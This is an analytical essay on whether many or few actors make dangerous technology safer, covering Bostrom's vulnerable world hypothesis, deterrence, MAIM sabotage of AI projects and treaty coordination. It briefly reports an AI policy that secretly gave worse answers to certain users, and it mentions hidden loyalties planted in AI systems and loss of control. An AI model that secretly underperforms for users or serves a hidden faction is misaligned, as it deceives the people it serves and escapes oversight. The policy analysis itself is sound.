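Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks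 it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Even the certainty of being caught would not deter them. A first attack could also give others the idea, so in this case the actors' choices would be linked in a way that increases the danger.

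How many capable actors the world could tolerate depends on how much damage each could do. Most cities would probably survive if a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb. But if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to use such a weapon would reduce the risk by only 5% to 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the weapon would be. He treats it as roughly equally likely that one person could kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The range from one million to eight billion spans almost four factors of ten, and halving the number of attackers is a change of only 0.3 of a factor of ten, or about 8% of that range. On the same assumptions,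 halving the number of people with access to the weapon would also reduce the risk by about 8%, and cutting access a thousandfold would reduce it by about three quarters.

Some of the dangers Bostrom describes do not require many actors. If a nuclear first strike could safely destroy the other side's weapons, two ordinary governments might each attack out of fear that the other would, and closer surveillance of their citizens would not prevent this.

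Bostrom concludes that protection against all of these dangers would require two new abilities. States would have to be able to intercept almost anyone preparing an act of mass destruction, and some form of global governance would have to be able to prevent wars and make reluctant states take part. In Bostrom's extreme version, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers respond to alerts. Bostrom estimates that this system would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. Because it would take many years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, Bostrom raises the possibility of building it early and keeping it mostly switched off. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA so that laboratories don't need their own machines.

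Critics have questioned whether small groups are becoming more dangerous. In a November 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the paper of the same name and wrote that he had not yet seen data showing such a trend. He cited the technology writer Kevin Kelly's claim that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse, had also found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. This evidence predates the AI agents that now carry out cyberattacks. Past trends also cannot rule out a sudden discovery that makes small groups more dangerous, though they give no reason to expect one.

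Hanson also worried that planning around extreme scenarios leads to bad policy, since some extreme scenarios call for more government and others for less.

Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. The effect is named after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after suffering under the Cultural Revolution. Ćirković proposes opposing totalitarian ideologies and mapping possible technologies in advance so that governments can identify the dangerous ones. Most of the evidence for the effect comes from the novel. If halving the apocalyptic residual reduces the risk by only 5% to 10%, doubling it should increase the risk by a similarly small amount, so oppression would have to create many times more potential attackers to matter much.

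A more serious problem is that the government might misuse these powers. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect a dictatorship from rebellion, and that political progress might end for good if a harmful ideology took over a world government. Having only one all-powerful actor removes the danger of careless rivals, but it also leaves nobody able to correct that actor's mistakes.

### The case for more actors

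The same two dangers appear in the debate about who should build advanced AI. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, warns of small groups with biological and cyber weapons and of large actors that could use AI to establish totalitarian rule. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would hold much of this power.

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons, but objects to letting a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier. Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy, criticised in 2026, that could secretly make the company's AI give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy, but Konwinski's objection is that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. Konwinski also argues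 that safety comes from correcting errors, as in medicine and aviation, where many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

Aviation investigators learned a lot from crashes that killed hundreds of people, but nobody would want to learn that way from a disaster that killed millions. The comparison with aviation is stronger for flaws that outsiders can find in advance. As a remedy, Konwinski proposes a publicly and privately funded research commons where scientists outside the leading companies could use frontier-scale computing, but explicitly rejects "openness at all costs".

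More actors can also help produce best-shot goods. If five laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of finding a reliable way to control advanced AI, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. The benefit is smaller if they all try the same approach, and it disappears if a single laboratory with all their staff would have the same 67% chance. Konwinski expects an open commons to have less money than the largest companies, and thinks this could push its researchers towards ideas the companies overlook.

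*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with several competing ones. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the paper.

A single project would reduce racing among Western companies, but Hadshar and Davidson point out that competitors examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible. A single project might also give the United States a bigger lead over China, and so more time to slow down at a critical moment, but China might respond by merging its own projects. The effect on theft is unclear too. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but it would be a more valuable target.

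Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. No rival would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and it would be easier to give an AI system a hidden loyalty to one person or faction. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems to others. The government could impose checks and later remove them, whereas a competing company would not depend on the government's goodwill in the same way. Hadshar and Davidson think centralising is probably harmful overall, but they are very uncertain. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar suggested that several branches of government should have access to the best AI systems so that they can check one another.

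Other work from Forethought leans towards a shared project. *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively calls this the most desirable feasible option, but raises concerns about bureaucracy and concentrated power. One of its proposed models is Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project could turn into a world government, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to run the project under a temporary arrangement than for one company or country to control it.

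Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI within a framework set by government, with shareholders from many countries. This would spread ownership without giving more people the ability to cause harm. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, goes much further in his essay *Balance of Power*. He wants governments to require companies to share technology, and would rely on openly available defensive technology to deal with the dangers.

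Part of this disagreement arises because people are talking about different groups of actors. Power becomes concentrated mainly when too few actors build frontier systems, while the risk of misuse by small groups comes mainly from too many actors holding the weights and too many poorly supervised users. Ten companies could build frontier systems and check one another's work without any of them publishing the weights. Outside researchers could test a closed model through supervised access, although the company could withdraw that access if it disliked their findings. A company can't withdraw access to open weights in this way, and defenders can download them as easily as attackers can.

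### When the danger rises, stays flat or falls

A newcomer adds to the total danger if its own chance of causing harm exceeds the combined amount by which it reduces everyone else's. Suppose 100 actors each have a yearly risk of 0.1%, and another joins with the same risk. If its scrutiny or defensive work cuts each of the others' risk by a hundredth, to 0.099%, it removes about as much danger as it adds. In a group of ten, it would have to cut their risk by a tenth. So for the total danger to stay flat, each actor's risk must halve every time the group doubles. That is hard to sustain if later reviewers find fewer new flaws than earlier ones.

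The danger rises roughly in proportion to the number of actors when one act is enough to cause the harm, newcomers are as likely to be hostile as the first holders, and defences don't improve. It rises faster if newcomers are less careful than the existing actors, or if one attack encourages others. Published AI models that would help someone make a pandemic virus could meet all of these conditions.

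The danger hardly increases when newcomers are well screened, when they all depend on one safeguard that works, or when the harm requires something that only a few of them have. For example, a million more customers for a supervised AI service may add little danger if the company detects misuse and closes accounts.

Adding capable actors can reduce the danger when the existing ones are the main threat. A company or government with no rival might abuse its position, and a second capable actor could expose or resist the abuse. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued similarly, in a debate with Scott Sagan, that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons could make war less likely.

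Both effects can operate at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a sole holder of advanced AI has a 5% yearly chance of abusing its power, that this risk is divided by the number of holders, and that each holder also adds a 0.05% risk of misuse or accident. The total yearly risk is about 5% with one holder, 1% with ten and 5% again with 100. If the risk from a sole holder were 0.5% instead, the total would be lowest with about three holders.

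## Why is deterrence easier among a few states than among many actors?

One capable actor can deter another only by making an attack seem not worth attempting. The defender can threaten a loss that would leave the attacker worse off even if the attack succeeded (deterrence by punishment), or make the attack likely to fail (deterrence by denial). *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives economic sanctions as an example of punishment and arming a threatened ally as an example of denial. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to prevent the development of AI smarter than people.

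To deter attacks by threatening punishment, a defender must be able to identify the attacker, have something to retaliate against, keep enough force after an attack to retaliate, convince potential attackers that it would, and make clear in advance what would provoke it. Two hostile superpowers can meet all five requirements. Nine states can meet them with more difficulty, and a government facing thousands of unknown groups can meet very few.

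### Finding the culprit

If only two states can carry out an attack, the victim knows that the other one did it. Each additional state that can carry out the attack gives the victim another suspect to consider.

Suppose n suspects are equally likely to be guilty at first. Investigators then find evidence, such as a familiar piece of code, that is 20 times more likely to turn up if one particular suspect did it than if any other did. If each suspect starts with a weight of 1, the evidence raises that suspect's weight to 20, so the probability that this suspect is guilty is 20/(20 + n − 1). To be 90% sure, investigators would need evidence that is 9 × (n − 1) times more likely if that suspect did it.

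| Suspects | Probability of guilt with evidence 20 times likelier | Strength of evidence needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (two capable states) | 100% | none |
| 3 | 91% | 18 times |
| 8 (nine capable states) | 74% | 63 times |
| 200 | 9% | about 1,800 times |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | about 90,000 times |

A government that retaliated at 9% confidence would probably hit an innocent party. Attackers know this and can expect it to hesitate.

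Investigators would do better than in this example if motive ruled out most suspects, and worse if the attacker planted false clues. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communications. If this made the evidence only twice as likely to point to the real culprit as to any other suspect, the probability of identifying the culprit among three suspects would fall to 50%. Open-weight models also remove a source of evidence. When an attacker uses a closed model, the developer's records may lead investigators to an account, but tracing an attack to an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 shows only that the attacker had a file anyone can download.

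### Something to lose, and forces that survive

A state has cities, factories and a government that it cannot move, so other states can threaten to retaliate against them. A criminal gang may have only a few rented servers and members in four countries. The threat of prison deters most people, but it weakens if the number of attackers grows and the number of police does not. If police can pursue 100 serious attacks a year, 100 attackers who each carry out one attack can all expect to be investigated, while 10,000 would each face a 1% chance of investigation.

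Retaliation also requires forces that survive the first attack. In the 1940s and 1950s, the United States had more and better nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how American planners first tried to preserve that lead. As the gap narrowed, states turned to a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. From the early 1960s, each side accepted that neither could win a nuclear war, a situation known as mutually assured destruction.

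*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how the risk of a second strike affects the incentive to strike first. Suppose a first strike takes resources worth I to launch, disarms the enemy with probability π, and brings damage D in return if it fails. The attacker breaks even when the prize is worth (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With I = 1 and D = 100, a strike that is 90% likely to succeed is worthwhile for any prize above about 12, while one that is 10% likely to succeed requires a prize above 910.

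New technology could raise π faster than states can respond. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear missiles, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. An AI system might find a way to track submarines in much less time.

Deterrence requires forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. This requirement is easier to meet against a small enemy, since no gang can destroy a great power's armed forces. Among states, it gets harder to meet as their number grows, because new nuclear powers tend to start with a few vulnerable weapons, and a state that has fought one rival still needs forces to deter the others.

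### Threats between many pairs

Threats and warnings pass between pairs of actors, and n actors form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Two states form one pair, nine form 36 and twenty form 190. Many of these pairs, such as Britain and France, are friendly and do not need to deter each other. But every hostile pair needs a shared understanding of what would provoke retaliation, and a way to clear up mistakes during a crisis.

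The balance between one pair of rivals also affects the balance between others. Two rivals can feel secure with 1,000 warheads each. If three rivals each want as many warheads as the other two combined, no set of arsenals will satisfy them all. States that want only enough weapons to retaliate can avoid this arms race, though they still have to consider a joint attack. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, which Fujimoto and Benz cite, the US government expected to face two major nuclear rivals, Russia and China, by 2030. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

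A third state can also make a threat less credible. Retaliating does the defender some harm, and a bystander gains when two of its rivals damage each other. The defender may therefore hesitate to retaliate, although the attacker may hesitate to attack for the same reason.

A government can address thousands of potential attackers only through laws and public warnings. Published penalties can deter burglars, but a government cannot contact an unidentified gang to ask whether a power cut was deliberate.

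### Waltz and Sagan on more nuclear states

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether more nuclear states would be worse. Waltz argued for the gradual spread of nuclear weapons in a 1981 paper subtitled *More May Be Better*. Leaders have often started conventional wars because they expected a quick and easy victory, as many did in 1914. Nobody can expect one against a state with nuclear weapons, because a few warheads that survived an attack could destroy several of the attacker's cities. Waltz concluded that small arsenals are enough to deter, even if leaders are not especially wise.

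Waltz relied mostly on the historical record. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a major war against each other, despite decades of hostility. When Soviet and Chinese troops killed one another on the Ussuri River in 1969, both governments kept the fighting local. China did not become more aggressive after it acquired the bomb under Mao Zedong, whom many foreigners considered reckless.

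Sagan replied, in a book the two published together in 1995, that military organisations rather than ideally rational leaders control nuclear weapons day to day. These organisations follow routines, protect their own interests and hide their mistakes. Sagan drew much of the evidence from the American armed forces, which had more money and experience than most newcomers would. Some senior officers favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, and civilian leaders overruled them, but a state under military rule might have no civilians able to do so. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US Air Force went ahead with a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile from California, although Soviet observers could have mistaken it for an attack. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN inspector said that a bomb built to Iraq's design might explode if it fell off a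 desk.

Waltz and Sagan drew opposite lessons from the war that India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons. Waltz emphasised that neither country escalated, while Sagan pointed out that Pakistani officers had started the fighting partly because they thought nuclear weapons would protect them from a large counterattack.

The historical record is too short to settle the question. By 2026, 77 years had passed since the first Soviet test without a nuclear war. Even if the annual risk had been 1%, there would have been a 46% chance of no nuclear war in that time.

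Waltz's argument depends on leaders having a country to lose, so it does not extend to small groups. Sagan's argument applies to any organisation that handles something dangerous, including an AI company, and each additional organisation adds its own routines and mistakes.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence over AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which also covers nonproliferation.

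MAIM concerns states that could disable one another's AI projects, chiefly the United States and China. Each state deters the others from trying to get so far ahead in AI that nobody could resist it. A state that built superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might use it to dominate its rivals, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to begin. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that they are describing incentives that already exist, not calling for attacks.

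Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project preemptively. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) therefore argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM does not require states to be able to strike back after an attack or to identify the attacker. A government may hold back because it expects someone to stop its project, even if it could never prove who.

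MAIM requires that states can see one another's projects well enough to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary development, and that the projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja think that frontier projects are vulnerable for now because they need billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to discuss which actions would bring which responses, accept inspections and avoid protecting data centres in ways that would alarm rivals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that states could reduce their AI infrastructure. This would lengthen the breakout time, which is the time a state would need to reach a dangerous capability after deciding to break the rules.

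These requirements are why MAIM assumes a few large projects that rivals can locate. Suppose that each state has one project, and that each state watching another has an independent 2% chance every year of wrongly concluding that its rival is making a bid for dominance. With two states, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 4% a year. With nine states, there are 72 such judgements and the chance is about 77%. If a project needed only a small cluster of ordinary chips, rivals would not know where to look and could not credibly threaten it. MAIM therefore suits frontier targets and offers little protection against fixed-capability ones.

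### Critics and replies

Most critics doubt that MAIM would work even between two states. Wildeford and Delaney note that a missile launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which seems to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion, would be a recognisable threshold. They expect this recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence. MIRI objects that AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, and that waiting until research is fully automated would leave almost no margin for error.

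Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not require an exact red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But progress inside a laboratory is much harder to see than a national power cut.

Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to superintelligence deterrence is poor visibility (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, AI Frontiers, 2025). A state that counted chips and data centres could mistake a national cloud-computing programme for a bid for superintelligence, or miss a real bid that depended on better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than frontier models in the United States. Arms inspectors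 have usually had something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons that the warheads gave off. Inspectors have no comparable instrument for measuring what an AI system can do.

MIRI adds that the argument is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM, and that deterrence would give states a reason to accept inspections. Their reply answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but does not explain how the threat would work before inspections began.

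The threat of sabotage may also be too weak to deter a government. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the think tank RAND argued that a government that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, and it loses 5 if its project fails. Continuing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above about 5%. MIRI reports that when American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's AI projects in war games, the attacks slowed the projects but never halted them. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

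To deter a determined rival, a state might therefore have to threaten much more than the rival's project, which would increase the risk of war. Wildeford and Delaney think that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping everyone. A state that has to protect its project will have less to spend on research, and it may choose slower and safer methods if those are less likely to provoke an attack.

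The claim that MAIM does not need attribution is also weaker when more than two states are capable of sabotage. If an American project failed for unknown reasons in a world with one such rival, Washington would know whom to suspect. With eight such rivals, it might retaliate against the wrong one. And if it took the failure for an accident, it would not learn that the project had gone further than a rival would tolerate.

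### Proposals in 2026

Some 2026 papers look for ways to make attacks on AI projects less tempting. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a state that feared for its sovereignty might risk nuclear war to stop a rival's AI project. It suggests, among other measures, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring AI-fuelled conflict by making the AI industry more resilient and preparing countermeasures to rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without limiting the pace of AI progress.

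*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit itself to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure. MAIM would rely on some of those same attacks to keep the peace. In September, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that a former American security official wanted the country to consider strikes on Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI. In October, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argued in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking such a race. They also warned that fear of a disarming first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

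Mazarr's alternative to MAIM would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while protecting, hiding and dispersing their own. This contradicts MAIM, which depends on the projects staying visible and vulnerable. The disagreement is about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that one state could leap ahead once AI systems do the research themselves. Mazarr expects progress to come in many steps, faster in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would give one side total dominance. If Mazarr is right, there may never be a project worth a war to stop, but if he is wrong, hiding and protecting projects would make the leap harder to see and prevent.

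### What still works among many actors

Deterrence by denial works without identifying attackers or communicating with them. A criminal who wants money will attack only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of an attempt. If a paralysed hospital would pay $1 million and an attempt costs $10,000, the attack loses money when the chance of success is below 1%. At $85, the price of one long attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 in AISI's tests, the chance would have to be below about one in 12,000. Cheap AI agents therefore weaken denial unless the hospital makes attacks over a hundred times less likely to succeed or reduces the gain. Reducing the gain is often easier, since a hospital that can restore its systems within a day has little reason to pay.

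Punishment can still help deter attacks. For someone who would pay $100,000 to avoid prison, a 1% chance of prison is equivalent to a cost of $1,000. Added to the $85, this means the attack pays only if its chance of success is above about one in 900. Denial does not deter people who will attack whatever the consequences, though it may still stop them.

A victim can also hold governments responsible for groups on their territory. It then has to deter about 200 governments, all of which have something to lose, instead of thousands of unknown attackers. In international law, a group's actions count as those of a state if the state instructed, directed or controlled the group. The standard of proof is high. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, although it had financed, trained and armed them.

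A state can also be liable for what it knowingly allows. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships that struck mines in its waters. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the court concluded that Albania must have known about them and failed to warn of them. A victim who can show where an attack came from, and that the government there knew about it, may therefore not need to identify the attacker. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on a similar but voluntary norm for harmful acts through computer networks.

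Pressure on a state to act against criminals in its territory sometimes works. In May 2021 an attack by the criminal group DarkSide led to the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. President Biden said there was no evidence of Russian government involvement, but Russia had some responsibility to act because the attackers were there. In January 2022 Russia raided the homes of suspected members of another gang, REvil, and said it was acting on an American request. The cooperation largely ended after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

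Holding governments responsible for attacks launched from their territory does little about attackers in the victim's own country, where an open-weight model works just as well. Attackers can also route their work through third countries to mislead investigators about where it began. Retaliating against a nuclear-armed state because it failed to arrest a gang could start a much larger war. The threat of retaliation is most credible against weak states, which are often the least able to police their own territory.

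## How many parties can an agreement hold?

A government that cannot deter every capable actor can try to reach an agreement with them, but this also gets harder as the number of parties grows. Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a lighthouse would cost 10 and be worth 100 in total to the shipping companies on a coast, which share the benefit equally. With five companies, each gains 20, so any of them would build it alone. With fifty, each gains only 2, so at least six have to split the cost to come out ahead. With 5,000, more than 500 have to contribute.

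Olson called the fifty companies an intermediate group. None of them would pay alone, but each would notice if another stopped paying, so they can bargain. The 5,000 form a latent group, in which one company's refusal goes unnoticed. Olson thought latent groups would organise only if members received a separate benefit for contributing, such as cheaper insurance, or faced a penalty for refusing.

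Larger groups also make it more tempting to break a promise. *The Tragedy of Productivity* traces this point to the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose a developer gains 1 unit by breaking a pause in AI training, and the breach causes 4 units of harm, shared equally by all developers. With two developers, the one that breaks the pause bears 2 units of harm and is worse off than if it had kept its word. With ten, it bears only 0.4 and comes out ahead.

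### Treaties without an enforcer

States have no court to enforce a treaty the way a national court enforces a contract between companies, and they can refuse to join a treaty or withdraw from one. Barrett therefore argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that treaties have to be self-enforcing. Each member must prefer staying to leaving, and when one cheats, the others must prefer punishing it to forgiving it.

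Suppose each country can spend 3 a year on cutting pollution, which brings a benefit of 2 to every country, including itself. No country would do this alone. If two countries both pay, each gets 4 − 3 = 1. If one cheats, it gets 2 that year and its partner loses 1. The partner can then demand to take the next year off while the cheater pays. The partner gets 2 from this and only 1 from forgiving, so the threat is credible.

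If three countries all pay, each ends up with 3. If one cheats, the other two could punish it by not paying for a year, but each would get only 2 that year. They would do better to forgive, and the cheater knows it. With ten countries, each of the others would get 17 by forgiving and 2 by punishing. The more countries cooperate, the more each loses by suspending cooperation. Barrett finds more generally that two countries can sustain full cooperation if they are patient enough, but three or more may not be able to. He also finds that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains, because only harsh penalties would then deter free riders.

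A treaty could instead name one of the ten countries to do the punishing. That country would get 18 during its year off, while the cheater would drop from 17 to 15, enough to make cheating unprofitable. In *A Climate Agreement with Full Participation* (2008), Froyn and Hovi showed that limiting the number of punishers in this way can, in principle, hold together a treaty of any size. In practice, the eight bystanders would also drop to 15, which would give them a strong reason to press for forgiving the cheater.

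Negotiators can also ask for less. If a treaty demands only what states are almost willing to do anyway, mild penalties are enough to keep them in. Barrett calls this a choice between "narrow but deep" and "broad but shallow" treaties. A broad treaty is often worth more when the first steps are the cheapest. If cutting x tonnes of pollution costs x², three countries that cut 10 tonnes each remove 30 tonnes at a cost of 300. A hundred countries that cut half a tonne each remove 50 tonnes at a cost of 25.

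A broad, shallow treaty is much less useful when harm begins at a threshold. If AI systems become dangerous above a certain level of capability, a hundred governments could each agree to train slightly smaller models and still all build dangerous ones.

States comply with most of the treaties they sign, but Barrett points out that this may be because the treaties require little. He also argues that negotiators should worry more about countries leaving than cheating, because a penalty large enough to deter a country from leaving will also deter it from smaller breaches. The negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases focused mostly on targets and timetables, and Barrett correctly feared that weak participation would undermine it. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew in 2011.

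### Why the last holdout sometimes matters

With a summation good, a treaty can work without small parties. If 200 countries are each 99% likely to join a climate agreement, about two will stay out, and the loss is small unless they are large emitters. With a weakest-link good, a single absentee can spoil the result, and the chance that all 200 join is only 13%.

Organisers of a weakest-link good therefore have to find out why each holdout is not contributing. They can give money to a country that is too poor to contribute and send experts to one that lacks the skills. If a government has other priorities, they can offer payments or threaten sanctions. If people in the country oppose the goal, all of these measures may fail.

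Smallpox could be eradicated only if every infected country eliminated it. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign, the disease was endemic in 31 countries and infected 10 to 15 million people a year. Governments had approved the campaign's budget by a margin of only two votes. Rich countries had a strong interest in paying for it. The United States had not had an outbreak since 1949 but was still spending about $150 million a year to protect itself, while the whole campaign cost about $300 million over thirteen years. Both sides of the Cold War helped. The Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine, and the United States supported vaccination in twenty countries of West and Central Africa.

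The last countries to succeed were mostly poor ones that needed outside help. In India, health workers searched for cases house by house and offered rewards for reports, and the country had its last case in 1975. Bangladesh followed later that year. Ethiopian officials had been reluctant to start because they considered malaria more urgent, so WHO paid most of the costs there. Ethiopia's last case came in 1976, but by then the virus had spread to nomads in Somalia. Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in the Somali town of Merca, caught the last natural case in October 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

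The campaign to eradicate polio began in 1988, when the disease paralysed about 350,000 people a year in more than 125 countries, and aimed to finish by 2000. It has cost more than $20 billion. India had its last case of wild polio in 2011, and WHO certified Africa free of the wild virus in 2020. Pakistan and Afghanistan have never stopped the wild virus from spreading. They came close in 2021, with five cases between them, but had 99 in 2024.

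Part of the difference is medical. Nearly everyone with smallpox had a visible rash, so workers could find each case and vaccinate the people around it. Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can circulate for months before anybody notices. Copies of a dangerous AI model would be closer to polio in this respect.

Distrust has also kept polio circulating. In 2003 leaders in northern Nigeria suspended vaccination after rumours that the vaccine caused infertility. Kano state did not resume for about a year, and the virus spread from Nigeria to some twenty countries that had been free of it. Kano resumed after its government found a supplier in Indonesia, another country with a large Muslim population. In 2011 the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination campaign in Pakistan to look for Osama bin Laden. The next year, militants in Waziristan, a region on the Afghan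 border, banned polio vaccination until American drone strikes stopped, and gunmen killed vaccinators elsewhere in the country. Pakistan had 306 polio cases in 2014.

WHO responded that year by recommending that Pakistan require travellers to show proof of vaccination before leaving the country. This put pressure on the government, but it did not control all the places where the virus was circulating. A treaty among states has the same limitation when the weakest link is an armed group or a criminal gang.

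### Coordination in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), Harrison and Hirshleifer tested how well pairs of players provide these goods under the three aggregation rules when nobody can force them to. In the best-shot game, the first unit of the good was worth $1.00 to each player and each further unit was worth five cents less than the one before, while every unit cost 82 cents to provide. If the first player contributed nothing, the second did best by providing four units, which earned the first player $3.70 and the second only 42 cents. When players moved in turn, free riding was greatest under the best-shot rule and least under the weakest-link rule, as Hirshleifer had predicted. When they moved at the same time, they still made some progress towards the ideal.

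The favourable result for weakest-link goods depends on group size. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), each player chose a number from 1 to 7. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times the player's own number. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

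In groups of 14 to 16 people, about 31% chose 7 in the first round and only 2% chose 1. But a few low choices reduced the payoff of everyone who had chosen high. By the fourth round the minimum was 1 in every group, and in the tenth 72% of players chose 1. Of the 14 pairs that kept the same partners, 12 settled on 7. Brooks's calculation helps explain the difference, since a player in a large group must be almost certain that every other member will choose high before a high choice pays.

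In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), Roberto Weber tried to build large groups out of successful small ones. Groups that started with twelve members fell to the lowest effort. Others started as pairs, and Weber added members slowly, showing each newcomer how the group had played so far. Several of these groups kept their minimum effort above 1, the lowest level, when they reached twelve members, though some collapsed on the way. When newcomers had not seen the group's history, effort collapsed.

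The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, grew in a similar way. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it at first, and every UN member has since joined. The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out, so its growth isn't a clean test of Weber's result.

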